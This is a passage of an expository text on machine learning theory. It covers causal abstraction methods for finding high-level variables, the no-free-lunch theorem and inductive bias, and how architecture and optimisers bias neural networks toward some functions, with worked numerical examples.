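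Finding these groups by experiment alone would mean testing every possible image. But Chalupka and colleagues prove that in almost all models of this kind, images with the same observed probability also have the same effect. We can therefore find the four groups in the first column by passive observation, test only one image from each, and merge the groups whose effects agree. The overview *Causal Feature Learning* (2017) describes reducing the number of experiments as one of the main aims of the approach.

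The exceptions occur only when images with different effects happen to have exactly the same observed probability. If the hidden factor added 0.3 instead of 0.5, an image with only a vertical bar and one with only a horizontal bar would both have an observed probability of 0.4, although their effects would be 0.25 and 0.55. They would be grouped together based on passive observation, and a single experiment on that group would not reveal the difference. With a small sample, nearly equal probabilities can cause the same mistake.

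*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015), by the same three researchers, groups effects as well as causes. It also defines an intervention on a high-level variable as setting the low-level variables to any state in the chosen group. We can pick any state because all the states in a group have the same effect. This was not true of total cholesterol, where states with the same total could have different effects.

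The same idea can recover a variable of the pairwise algorithm for hierarchical equality. If each object is 0 or 1, the first pair has four states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. For any given second pair, 00 and 11 lead to the same answer, and 01 and 10 lead to the opposite one. Grouping the states by their effects therefore gives B₁, the variable for whether the first pair matches, without anyone having proposed it.

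But this works only because we grouped the states of the first pair and checked their effects for each second pair separately. If we average over random second pairs, the answer is yes half the time for all four states, so we can't recover B₁. If we group the states of all four objects at once, we recover only the final answer. Someone still has to choose which variables to group and which effect to measure.

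### Answering causal questions from limited data

*Neural Causal Abstractions* builds constructive abstractions by clustering both variables and their values. In a study of diet, for example, grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein could become a single variable, calories, computed as 4C + 9F + 4P. Twenty grams of carbohydrate would have the same value as twenty grams of protein, 80 calories.

The value clusters are again chosen on the assumption that merged values have the same effects. Calories would fail this test if only protein affected body weight. In the paper's simplified model, the risk of heart disease is 90 per cent when LDL is high and HDL is low, and 10 per cent otherwise. Total cholesterol fails the test here, but the difference between LDL and HDL passes because it merges "both are high" with "both are low", which carry the same risk.

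Checking the condition requires some knowledge of the mechanisms. Without that knowledge, the only clustering sure to be valid keeps every value separate. The method can then train a neural network to re-express each variable in a more convenient form, but it can't safely simplify the variable.

Even with the right clusters, passive observation isn't enough to determine what an intervention would do. The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer drug that patients take in two doses. The drug helps only wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both doses. Of the patients who take both, 85 per cent recover, but if everyone had to take both, only 50 per cent would recover.

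Suppose we merge the two doses into one variable, treatment, and leave out wealth. Treatment affects recovery, and the two also share a hidden cause. Two high-level models can fit these causal links and all the observations, yet one predicts that 95 per cent of patients would recover if everyone took both doses, and the other predicts 29 per cent. If we keep wealth as a variable, the data determine the answer. Among treated patients, 10 per cent of the poor and 90 per cent of the wealthy recover, and each group is half the population, so 50 per cent would recover if everyone took both doses (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5).

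The researcher therefore has to supply a causal graph of the clusters, showing which ones affect which and which ones share hidden causes. The graph can leave out the links inside a cluster, so an image needs one node instead of thousands. The method then fits two neural models to the graph and the data. One maximizes the answer to the causal question, and the other minimizes it. If the two answers match, the researcher has the answer. If they don't, answering the question will take more data or assumptions.

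These neural networks are tools for studying some other system. When that system is itself a trained network, we already know its graph and mechanisms and can run any intervention. Given valid clusters, we can compute each high-level mechanism directly by choosing any low-level values that match its inputs, running the network's mechanisms on them and translating the result. The hard part is finding the clusters, which this method takes as given.

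### Finding factors in the pattern of connections

Saulus and colleagues try to learn the clusters too. They assume that many low-level variables affect one another only through a few hidden factors, which become the high-level variables. Suppose three units X₁ to X₃ affect three later units Y₁ to Y₃ as follows, where 1 means that there is an effect:

| | Y₁ | Y₂ | Y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
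| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two factors can produce this table. Z₁ depends on X₁ and X₂ and affects Y₁ and Y₂, while Z₂ depends on X₂ and X₃ and affects Y₂ and Y₃. The smallest number of factors that reproduces a table is its Boolean rank, here 2. In general, the method looks for two tables of zeros and ones, Q and R, such that

Aᵢⱼ = 1 exactly when Qᵢₖ = 1 and Rⱼₖ = 1 for some factor k.

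A is the table of effects, Q shows which variables contribute to each factor, and R shows which variables each factor affects. The low-rank assumption is that there are far fewer factors than variables.

Low rank alone doesn't make the factors unique, so Saulus and colleagues also assume that every factor has anchors, meaning at least one variable that feeds only that factor and at least one that depends only on that factor. In the example, X₁ and Y₁ are anchors for Z₁, and X₃ and Y₃ are anchors for Z₂. We can find the anchors from the table alone. The row for X₂ contains all the 1s in the row for X₁ and more, so X₂ can't be an anchor, but no other row has all its 1s within the row for X₁ or the row for X₃. Saulus and colleagues prove that with anchors, the factors are unique except for their order, and that the model made of these factors is a causal abstraction of the low-level system.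 Unlike in a constructive abstraction, a variable can belong to several factors, as X₂ does.

The table doesn't determine a factor's values. We could double all the values of Z₁ and halve its effect on Y₁ and Y₂ without changing anything we can measure. If each factor is a weighted sum of its inputs, its values are unique except for scale and offset. Without some such assumption, any invertible relabelling of the values would fit the table equally well.

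The method trains a model to predict each low-level variable from the factors that affect it, while requiring anchors, few connections and no causal loops. It can learn from passive observations, interventions or both. The proof that the table can be learned from data assumes that the measured variables have no hidden common causes, and the researcher has to know the right number of factors.

### Linking models by their covariances

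*Learning Consistent Causal Abstraction Networks* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2026) begins with several models of the same system at different levels of detail. For example, teams of neuroscientists might each divide the brain into a different number of regions. The "network" in the title is a graph that connects each model to its abstractions, not a neural network.

The method needs only passive observations from each model, but its assumptions are strong. All the variables follow a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) with a mean of zero, so their covariances describe the data completely. Each high-level variable is a weighted sum of its own group of low-level variables, with squared weights that add up to 1. The researcher must also know the groups in advance. The method then looks for weights V that satisfy

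VᵀΣ_low V = Σ_high,

where the two Σs are the covariance matrices of the detailed model and the simpler one.

Suppose the detailed model has three independent variables with variances 1, 2 and 4, and the simpler one has two independent variables with variances 1.5 and 4. The first group contains X₁ and X₂, and the second contains X₃. If Z₁ = aX₁ + bX₂, we need a² + b² = 1 and a² + 2b² = 1.5, so a² and b² are both 0.5. One solution is Z₁ = 0.71X₁ + 0.71X₂.

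Another solution is Z₁ = 0.71X₁ − 0.71X₂, which fits the covariances equally well. But raising X₂ raises Z₁ in the first solution and lowers it in the second. We can't determine which is right from observations of this kind, so an abstraction that matches the covariances may not match the effects of interventions.

The covariances are more useful for ruling abstractions out. In this example, the smaller high-level variance has to lie between 1 and 2 and the larger one between 2 and 4, so a simpler model with variances 1.5 and 5 can't be an abstraction of this kind. D'Acunto and colleagues use a general version of this test to avoid searching for weights between models that can't match. They also skip some comparisons because if one model is an abstraction of a second, and the second of a third, then the first is an abstraction of the third.

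### Results on synthetic systems

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from systems whose high-level variables the researchers chose themselves. D'Acunto and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data. When the covariances were consistent across all the models, it recovered several different networks of abstractions. On single pairs of models, it did about as well as earlier methods.

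*Neural Causal Abstractions* includes a simulated study of restaurant meals and body weight. Estimates of a dish's effect were more accurate with clustered variables than with raw ones. Another experiment used images of artificially coloured handwritten digits, in which most zeros were red. If we force the digit to be zero, the colour should no longer depend on it, so zeros of every colour should appear. An ordinary image generator still produced mostly red zeros, while the paper's method came closer to the right mix. In both experiments, the researchers supplied the causal graph.

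Saulus and colleagues generated systems with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, all with anchors. When at least one of the two steps, from variables to factors or from factors to variables, was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. In the cases where the researchers report a control, random mixtures of the true factors already scored between 0.64 and 0.70, which makes this result less impressive. The method scored between 0.73 and 0.93 in those cases. When both steps were non-linear, the average correlation fell to 0.63, as expected from the theory.

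### A trained network that tests for divisibility by 6

Saulus and colleagues also applied their method to five small networks that decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. The obvious algorithm checks whether the number is divisible by 2, checks whether it is divisible by 3, and answers yes if both are true. Each network had three hidden layers of 32 units and was almost always right.

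The researchers recorded all 96 units on 200,000 inputs. They also made 48,000 recordings in which they replaced one unit's activation with its value from another input. The method learned three factors from these data without any information about divisibility. The researchers then measured how closely the best factor matched each property, using ordinary correlation and a measure that also detects non-linear relationships. Both measures run from 0 to 1.

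| Property of the number | Correlation | Non-linear measure |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The method clearly found divisibility by 2, but this is the easiest property to find because it depends only on the last digit. The evidence for divisibility by 3 is weak. The sum of the digits, which people use to check divisibility by 3, did barely better than divisibility by 5, an irrelevant property.

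The weak result for 3 could mean that the method missed a variable, or that the networks don't have one. A network that first rules out odd numbers never has to compute whether an odd number is divisible by 3. We can't tell which explanation is right without an independent way to find out which algorithm the networks use.

The low-rank assumption is also doubtful here. Every unit in these networks receives input from every unit in the previous layer, so the true table of connections between two layers contains only ones and doesn't separate the units into groups. The method has to find a sparser table that predicts the activations well, and the theorem about anchors doesn't guarantee that such a table matches the network's algorithm.

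Correlation also can't show that a network uses a factor. An interchange intervention could test this. The number 9 is divisible by 3 but not by 2, and 14 is divisible by 2 but not by 3. If one factor plays the role of divisibility by 2, replacing its value for 9 with its value for 14 should make the network answer that 9 is divisible by 6. Saulus and colleagues leave interventions on the learned factors to future work.

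## Why learning from examples needs an inductive bias

Researchers who learn an abstraction from data need an assumption to select one of the many high-level models that fit. Any program that learns a function from examples also needs such an assumption, because many functions fit the same examples.

A Boolean function of three bits, a, b and c, assigns 0 or 1 to each of eight inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. If a learner has the correct labels for six of the inputs, four of these functions agree with all six labels.

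| Input abc | Label | OR | XOR | OR except at 111 | XOR except at 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | unknown | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

OR outputs 1 when at least one of a and b is 1, and XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of them is. The last two functions match OR and XOR on every input except 111, where they give the opposite output.

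Of the four functions that fit the six examples, two output 1 on 110 and two output 0, and the same is true for 111. The split would be even whatever the labels were, because each function that fits the examples can be paired with another that differs from it only on the unseen input in question. Even after a seventh example, two functions would remain, one for each possible output on the eighth input.

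In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell concluded that a learner can only repeat the labels it was given if it considers every possible function and judges them solely by whether they agree with the examples. To classify anything new, it needs another basis for choosing between functions, and Mitchell called any such basis a bias.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

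Mitchell's argument concerns a learner without a bias, while David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, from his 1996 paper *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, applies to learners whatever their bias.

Suppose our learner picks OR. It makes no mistakes on the two unseen inputs if the correct function is OR, two if it is XOR, and one if it is either of the others. On average, it gets half of the unseen inputs wrong. The average is the same whichever function it picks. The six training inputs can have 2⁶ = 64 combinations of labels, and each combination leaves four functions, so the average error over all 256 functions is also ½. In general,

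(1/N) Σ_f error(A, f) = ½

for every learner A and every set of training inputs that leaves out at least one input. N is the number of possible functions, and error(A, f) is the share of unseen inputs that A gets wrong when the correct function is f.

The sum gives every function the same weight and counts only unseen inputs. If we count all eight inputs, a learner that memorises the six labels has an average error of 1/8, while one that ignores them has an average error of ½. How we score mistakes also matters. In a working paper on the theorem, Wolpert notes that some learners do better than others on average if we use squared error. For example, always answering ½ gives an average squared error of ¼, whereas guessing 0 or 1 gives ½.

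The theorem applies even to cross-validation, which almost everyone trusts. To cross-validate, we hold back some labelled examples, train several candidate methods on the rest, and choose the one that best predicts the held-back labels. Anti-cross-validation chooses the one that predicts them worst. Averaged over all functions, the two procedures do equally well on unseen inputs.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, object that averaging uniformly over all functions amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all functions are equally likely, every unseen label is a fair coin toss, no matter how many examples we have. They see no reason to accept this assumption, or even to suppose that learning problems come from any probability distribution.

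Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that he uses the uniform distribution over problems as a mathematical tool and doesn't advocate it. In his view, the theorems show that a learner's success depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on, so recommending a learner requires an assumption about those problems. Real problems aren't uniformly distributed, but that alone doesn't justify choosing a particular learner, because their actual distribution could favour a different one. Wolpert makes this last point about search algorithms, but it applies equally to learning.

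Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that doesn't require averaging over problems. For every learner that turns data into a function, there is a problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. If our learner picks OR after these six examples, it does badly when the right answer is XOR, and a learner that always answers XOR does well. This shows that every such learner has an inductive bias, but it doesn't imply that all biases are equally good.

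### Restrictions and preferences

A restriction excludes some functions in advance. Suppose the learner considers only monotone functions, in which changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Of the four functions in the table, only OR is monotone, so six examples are enough to identify it. But if the correct function is XOR, the learner cannot find it, and once we add the example 110 with label 0, no monotone function fits the data.

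Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, describe this problem for learners that must express every concept in a fixed language. If the language can't describe a concept, the learner can't acquire it. Utgoff and Mitchell suggest a framework for extending the language automatically.

Many standard algorithms leave the restriction to the user. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, such an algorithm takes two inputs, the data and a set of allowed functions, and might then choose the allowed function with the fewest training errors. Learning theory can justify this procedure relative to the chosen set, but the user has to determine whether the set contains a good function.

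A preference ranks the functions without excluding any. A learner that prefers short formulas can pick OR after six examples and still switch to XOR when it receives the input 110 with label 0.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls preferences of this kind soft inductive biases, and argues that they are better than restrictions for building general learners. His main example is fitting a curve f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + … + w_J x^J. The traditional way to avoid wild curves is to keep J small. Wilson allows a large J and minimises

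−log p(y | f) + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

The first term is large when the curve fits the data badly, and the second penalises higher powers of x more heavily than lower ones.

Suppose the curve has to pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1), with J = 2 and γ = 10. The straight line x has a penalty of 10, and the parabola x² has a penalty of 100. The slightly bent curve 0.91x + 0.09x² has the lowest penalty, 9.1, because the penalty squares each weight, so moving a little weight from x to x² lowers the total. Wilson's description of the preferred curve as a straight line is therefore only approximately right.

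Wilson tested the idea on three regression problems of varying complexity. For every amount of training data, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty of this kind did at least as well as both a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one. He also cites work on molecules, whose properties don't change when we rotate them. A model with a soft preference for this symmetry did as well as one with the symmetry built in, and much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate or absent.

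### A prior over functions

Bayesian probability gives a preference exact numbers. If D is the set of labelled examples,

P(f | D) ∝ P(f) × P(D | f).

P(f) is the prior, the probability we give to f before seeing any examples. P(D | f) is the fit, the probability of the observed labels if f is the correct function. Their product, rescaled to sum to 1 over all functions, is the posterior. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) identifies inductive biases with the assumptions made about the function before any observations, which in this formula means the prior.

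If the labels have no errors, the fit is 1 for the four functions in the table and 0 for the other 252. With a uniform prior, each of the four has a posterior of ¼, and each unseen label is still equally likely to take either value. The no-free-lunch average assumes this uniform prior. A restriction also corresponds to a prior, which gives the excluded functions a probability of 0.

Now suppose the learner prefers short formulas. We write each function using a, b, c, AND, OR and NOT, count each of these as one symbol, and ignore brackets. The prior halves with each additional symbol.

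| Function | Shortest formula | Symbols | Relative prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | a OR b | 3 | 128 | 95.5% |
| XOR | (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) | 8 | 4 | 3.0% |
| OR except at 111 | (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b AND c) | 10 | 1 | 0.7% |
| XOR except at 111 | (a OR b) AND (c OR NOT (a AND b)) | 10 | 1 | 0.7% |

To predict the label of 110, we add the posterior probabilities of the functions that output 1 there, which gives 129/134, or 96 per cent. The result for 111 is the same. The examples haven't changed, so all of this confidence comes from the prior. If we then learn that the label of 110 is 0, only XOR and its variant remain, with relative weights of 4 and 1, so the probability of XOR rises from 3 to 80 per cent.

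Whether the confidence is justified depends on how often each function actually occurs. If functions occur in proportion to this prior, a learner that guesses OR after these six examples gets about 4 per cent of the unseen labels wrong, and one that guesses XOR gets 96 per cent wrong. If all functions are equally common, both get half wrong. Wolpert gives a general formula in which a learner's expected error depends on how well its guesses align with the true posterior.

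When labels can be wrong, the learner has to weigh simplicity against fit. The function that copies *a* takes one symbol to write, so its prior is four times that of OR, but it disagrees with two of the six labels. If one label in ten is wrong, the observed labels are (0.9/0.1)² = 81 times more likely under OR, which remains about 20 times more probable even after accounting for the prior. If four labels in ten are wrong, the observed labels are (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 times more likely under OR, and copying *a* becomes the more probable rule.

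### Description length and the choice of language

We can rewrite the posterior as a sum of lengths by taking logarithms. With a prior that halves for each symbol,

−log₂ P(f | D) = L(f) − log₂ P(D | f) + constant,

where L(f) is the number of symbols in the shortest formula for f. The second term is the number of bits we need to write down the labels once we know f. The most probable function is therefore the one that gives the shortest total description of the rule and the labels. This is the minimum description length principle.

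Kolmogorov complexity extends the idea from formulas to computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, in a fixed programming language. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. But fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are far more strings than short programs. No general procedure can find the shortest program, but the combined length of any compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit on the complexity.

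These definitions require a choice of language, and that choice is a bias. Suppose we remove OR from our list of symbols and add XOR. The XOR function now takes three symbols, and OR takes six, written as NOT (NOT a AND NOT b). With the same rule for the prior, XOR is eight times as probable as OR. The examples and the bias toward short formulas are the same, but the learner's predictions for both unseen inputs have reversed.

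The choice between general programming languages matters less as the data grow. We can run a program from one language in another by adding a translator of fixed length, so the complexities of the same data in the two languages differ by at most a constant. For a file of a billion bits, a constant of a few thousand bits is negligible. But when we compare two short rules, the constant can be far larger than the difference between their complexities.

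In 1954 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect to the no-free-lunch theorem. Goodman defined a thing as "grue" if we examine it before a certain future date and find it green, or if we don't examine it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. In English, "all emeralds are green" is the simpler generalisation, but in a language with "grue" as a basic word, "all emeralds are grue" is just as short.

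### Whether real problems are simple

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) accept the theorem but argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that its uniform average has little to do with real problems. After a million 1s in a row, a uniform distribution still makes 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. It also gives most of its weight to complicated functions. Of our 256 Boolean functions, only 12 have a formula of three symbols or fewer, and as the number of inputs grows, the share of functions that can be compressed shrinks toward zero.

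Real data can be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used a standard compression program to reduce a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. When they randomly shuffled the data first, the compressed data took up 837 megabytes, so structure in the text accounted for much of the reduction in size.

They also used neural networks to compress labels. A list of 1,000 yes-or-no labels normally takes 1,000 bits. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 90 per cent every time, recording the labels takes only 152 bits, plus the size of the compressed network and the decoding program. On most of the datasets they tried, the total was well below the size of the plain list, which is strong evidence that those labels weren't random.

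To show that different problems share this structure, the researchers arranged rows of data on subjects such as airline delays as images, then trained a small network designed for photographs on them. The network predicted well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. They also report that language models favour simple sequences, although the effect is tiny before training (an average complexity of 98.0, against 98.4 for random sequences).

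A mathematical guarantee connects simplicity to success on new inputs. Wilson states it for a rule h that a learner has chosen using n independent examples:

error on new inputs ≤ training error + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any prior fixed before seeing the examples. If the prior favours rules with short descriptions, we can calculate ln 1/P(h) from the size of the compressed network. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to one kilobyte has an error at most 24 percentage points above its training error. For one megabyte, the limit is over 700 points, which is useless. Wilson cites a network with millions of parameters (adjustable weights) for which the method guaranteed an error of at most 16.6 per cent on a standard image dataset.

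All of this is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random, a short rule almost never fits a large training set, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful. Wolpert argues that replies based on Kolmogorov complexity assume a prior that favours short programs. I think his logic is right, but Goldblum and colleagues have given good empirical reasons for the assumption. They acknowledge that they can't prove it for all datasets. Datasets are also a selected sample, because people tend to collect ones in which they expect to find a pattern.

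### Two simple rules for the same examples

A general preference for simplicity can still leave the learner with more than one reasonable rule. Suppose our language includes both OR and XOR as basic symbols. Each function then takes three symbols to write and fits all six examples, so the two have the same posterior. Their two variants depend on all three bits and take at least five symbols.

Both rules describe ordinary devices. A doorbell with two buttons rings when someone presses at least one of them. A hallway lamp with a switch at each end is often wired to light when exactly one switch is up. Here a and b are the buttons or switches, and c records whether it is raining. The designers of the two devices could have supplied the same six examples.

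The evidence that real problems are simple is a reason to prefer either rule to its more complicated variant, but not to prefer the doorbell to the lamp. The mathematical guarantee doesn't help either, because it covers only new inputs from the training distribution. If a and b are never both 1 in that distribution, OR and XOR both have zero error on it and differ only on inputs outside it.

We could break the tie by removing XOR from the language again. Without XOR, the learner assigned a probability of 96 per cent to the label of 110 being 1. That prediction is correct for the doorbell but wrong for the lamp. The simpler rule may be a shortcut that works only while some incidental regularity in the training data holds. To get the intended rule reliably, the designer has to include an example with both switches up or give the learner a bias based on what the device is for.

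## How architecture and optimiser favour some functions

We can write a preference for short formulas directly into a program that searches through them. A neural network doesn't search through formulas, so its biases come from its architecture, the starting values of its weights, and its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts those weights. The architecture consists of how the units connect and which fixed function each one applies. The designer chooses all three without specifying a rule for the network to learn, but each choice makes some rules easier to reach than others.

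### Convolution

Suppose a layer turns one grid of 32 by 32 numbers into another. In a dense layer, each of the 1,024 outputs has a separate weight for each of the 1,024 inputs, which makes 1,048,576 weights. A convolutional layer with one filter computes each output from the 3 by 3 block of inputs around it, using the same nine weights for every output.

Sharing weights makes the layer shift-equivariant, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. In symbols,

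f(Tx) = T f(x),

where x is the input, f is the layer and T is a shift. Take a one-dimensional filter that subtracts from each number the number to its left. It turns 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0. If we move the 1 one place to the right, the output is 0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, which is the old output moved one place to the right. (At the edges, the equation is exact only if the grid wraps round.)

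Convolution is a restriction in the sense of the previous section. A dense layer can compute everything a convolutional layer can, by repeating the filter's nine weights for each output and setting the rest to 0, but it has to learn each copy separately. Suppose the object of interest appears only in the left half of the training images and the right half is always black. Ordinary training then leaves the dense layer's weights for the right half unchanged, as with the unseen objects in the equality task, so the layer learns nothing about objects there. The convolutional layer applies the filter it learned on the left to both halves. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), a survey of landmark image models, describes two assumptions as the main biases of convolutional networks. One is that the same filter is useful everywhere in the image, and the other is locality, the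 assumption that nearby pixels belong together.

Many image classifiers then discard the position, for example by keeping only a filter's largest output over the whole grid. The result is invariance, f(Tx) = f(x). This helps in deciding whether a photograph contains a cat, but not in deciding which lung contains a tumour.

### Attention and position

A transformer uses attention instead of filters. For each token, an attention head compares a query vector with the key vectors of the tokens it can attend to, converts the scores into weights, and takes the weighted sum of those tokens' value vectors. If every token can attend to every other and nothing marks their positions, then f(Tx) = T f(x) holds for every reordering T, not just for shifts. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same three vectors in a different order. Transformers therefore need a positional encoding, and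 each kind of encoding has its own bias.

An absolute encoding gives every position its own label, so what a model learns about positions 3 and 5 may not carry over to positions 103 and 105. Rotary encoding, or RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on position only through the difference between their angles, which is the same for 3 and 5 as for 103 and 105.

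*Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether transformers can extend periodic patterns to new cases. Transformers with RoPE could continue a sequence that repeats exactly, while those with absolute position encodings did much worse. But the RoPE models failed when every number doubled from one cycle to the next. They also failed on many combinations of two cycles. For example, adding the repeating cycles 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2 gives 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 5. The models learned the combinations in the training data but not new combinations of familiar cycle lengths, and they did badly on longer cycles. The paper offers a proof that relative position can't determine such rules, but transformers also use the tokens themselves, so the experiments are better evidence. Other architectures failed in similar ways, which suggests that attention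 isn't the only cause.

Another encoding, ALiBi, lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. *What DINO saw* (2026) compares the image transformer DINOv2 with a version that uses ALiBi. Both models labelled the regions of pictures and were scored from 0 to 1 on how well their regions overlapped the true ones. When the researchers shifted the pictures with wrap-around, the ALiBi version still scored 0.769, as expected from a nearly equivariant model. The original's score fell only slightly, from 0.762 to 0.760. When they rotated the pictures a quarter turn, both models scored below 0.46, since neither encoding makes a model equivariant to rotation.

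### Softmax and sigmoid attention

The function that turns attention scores into weights is another choice. The standard one, softmax, makes a token's weights sum to 1, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. Suppose a token attends to four tokens. If one of them has a score of 3 and the others have 0, it receives a weight of 0.87. If a second also has a score of 3, each of the two receives 0.48. A sigmoid instead computes each weight from that token's score alone, apart from a correction for the number of tokens. In this example, it gives a token with a score of 3 a weight of 0.83, whatever the other scores are.

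In *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026) trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with 124 million parameters and 12 heads in each layer. They used sigmoid in 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 of the heads and softmax in the rest. They trained each version five times on the same web text, with matching starting weights and data order, and then, without further training, measured its perplexity on 15 other kinds of text. A perplexity of 21 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 21 equally likely tokens.

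| Text | All softmax | Half and half | All sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, as in training | 21.26 | 21.37 | 21.79 |
| News | 24.47 | 24.75 | 24.81 |
| Tweets | 133.65 | 140.10 | 152.92 |
| Biomedical papers | 64.29 | 60.51 | 47.24 |
| Scientific preprints | 104.98 | 99.50 | 76.86 |

The all-sigmoid model's perplexity was 2.5 per cent higher than the all-softmax model's on web text, but on scientific preprints the all-softmax model's was 37 per cent higher. A designer who chose the attention function by performance on held-out web text would pick softmax, which was the worst of the five versions on preprints.

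The difference stayed below 2 per cent on news and novels. In general, softmax did better on short, informal text and sigmoid on long, technical text. Kang and colleagues suggest this is because a few words carry most of the information in a tweet, while a step in a proof may depend on many earlier ones. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and one set of conversations doesn't fit the pattern. They also tested only one model size and one training corpus.

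### How the starting point and the optimiser choose a solution

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example, the input (1, 2) with the target 5. Every pair of weights with

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

fits perfectly. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights in proportion to the input, so it always moves them along the direction (1, 2). From (0, 0), with a step size of 0.05, it goes to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), and approaches (1, 2). From (5, 0) the error is already 0, so the weights stay there. On the new input (2, 1), the first model predicts 4 and the second predicts 10.

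The point (1, 2) is the solution closest to (0, 0). Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that gradient descent on a linear model always ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. Researchers call this an implicit bias because the training objective does not favour nearby solutions.

The result also depends on the optimiser. Adam, long the default for large networks, divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Here the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, but the division cancels this difference, so both weights grow equally, to 1.67.

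We can change the solution again by rewriting the model so that each weight is the square of a trainable number. Gradient descent then changes a weight more slowly when it is small, so the weight that gets ahead grows even faster. If both weights start at 0.001 and the steps are very small, the weights end near (0.05, 2.48), a solution that almost ignores the first input.

| Starting weights | Method | Final weights | Prediction for (2, 1) |
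|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 4 |
| (5, 0) | Gradient descent | (5, 0) | 10 |
| (0, 0) | Adam | (1.67, 1.67) | 5 |
| (0.001, 0.001) | Gradient descent, weights as squares | (0.05, 2.48) | 2.6 |

All four have zero training error.

### What is proved beyond linear regression

In classification, the weights usually have no final value. If a linear classifier labels every training example correctly, doubling its weights makes it more confident and lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing. Under gradient descent, their direction still converges to the maximum-margin direction, which makes the score of the least confidently classified training example as large as possible for weights of a given length.

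For gradient descent, "length" means the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and for Adam it means the size of the largest weight. If the only training example is (1, 2) with the label "yes", the weights converge to the direction (1, 2) under gradient descent and (1, 1) under Adam. The new input (2, −1.5) then gets a negative score from the first classifier and a positive score from the second, so they label it differently.

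Vardi reviews how far such results extend to networks with several layers. In fully connected networks without activation functions, gradient descent still finds the ordinary maximum-margin classifier. If each unit instead connects to only one unit in the next layer, gradient descent favours classifiers that use few inputs, as in the example with squares.

For non-linear networks, the main results concern homogeneous ones, in which multiplying all the weights by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. Plain ReLU networks without offsets are an example. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) shows that once the loss is small enough, gradient descent moves toward a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a maximum, and *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021)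 shows that the point may not even be a local optimum. This margin is also a property of the weights rather than of the function, so it's less clear what it implies for new inputs.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the result to Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser that has spread quickly because it trains faster. The paper proves that each optimiser favours a large margin under its own measure of length. The main theorems require a smooth network, a falling step size and weights whose direction converges, and the proofs omit a small constant that Adam uses in practice.

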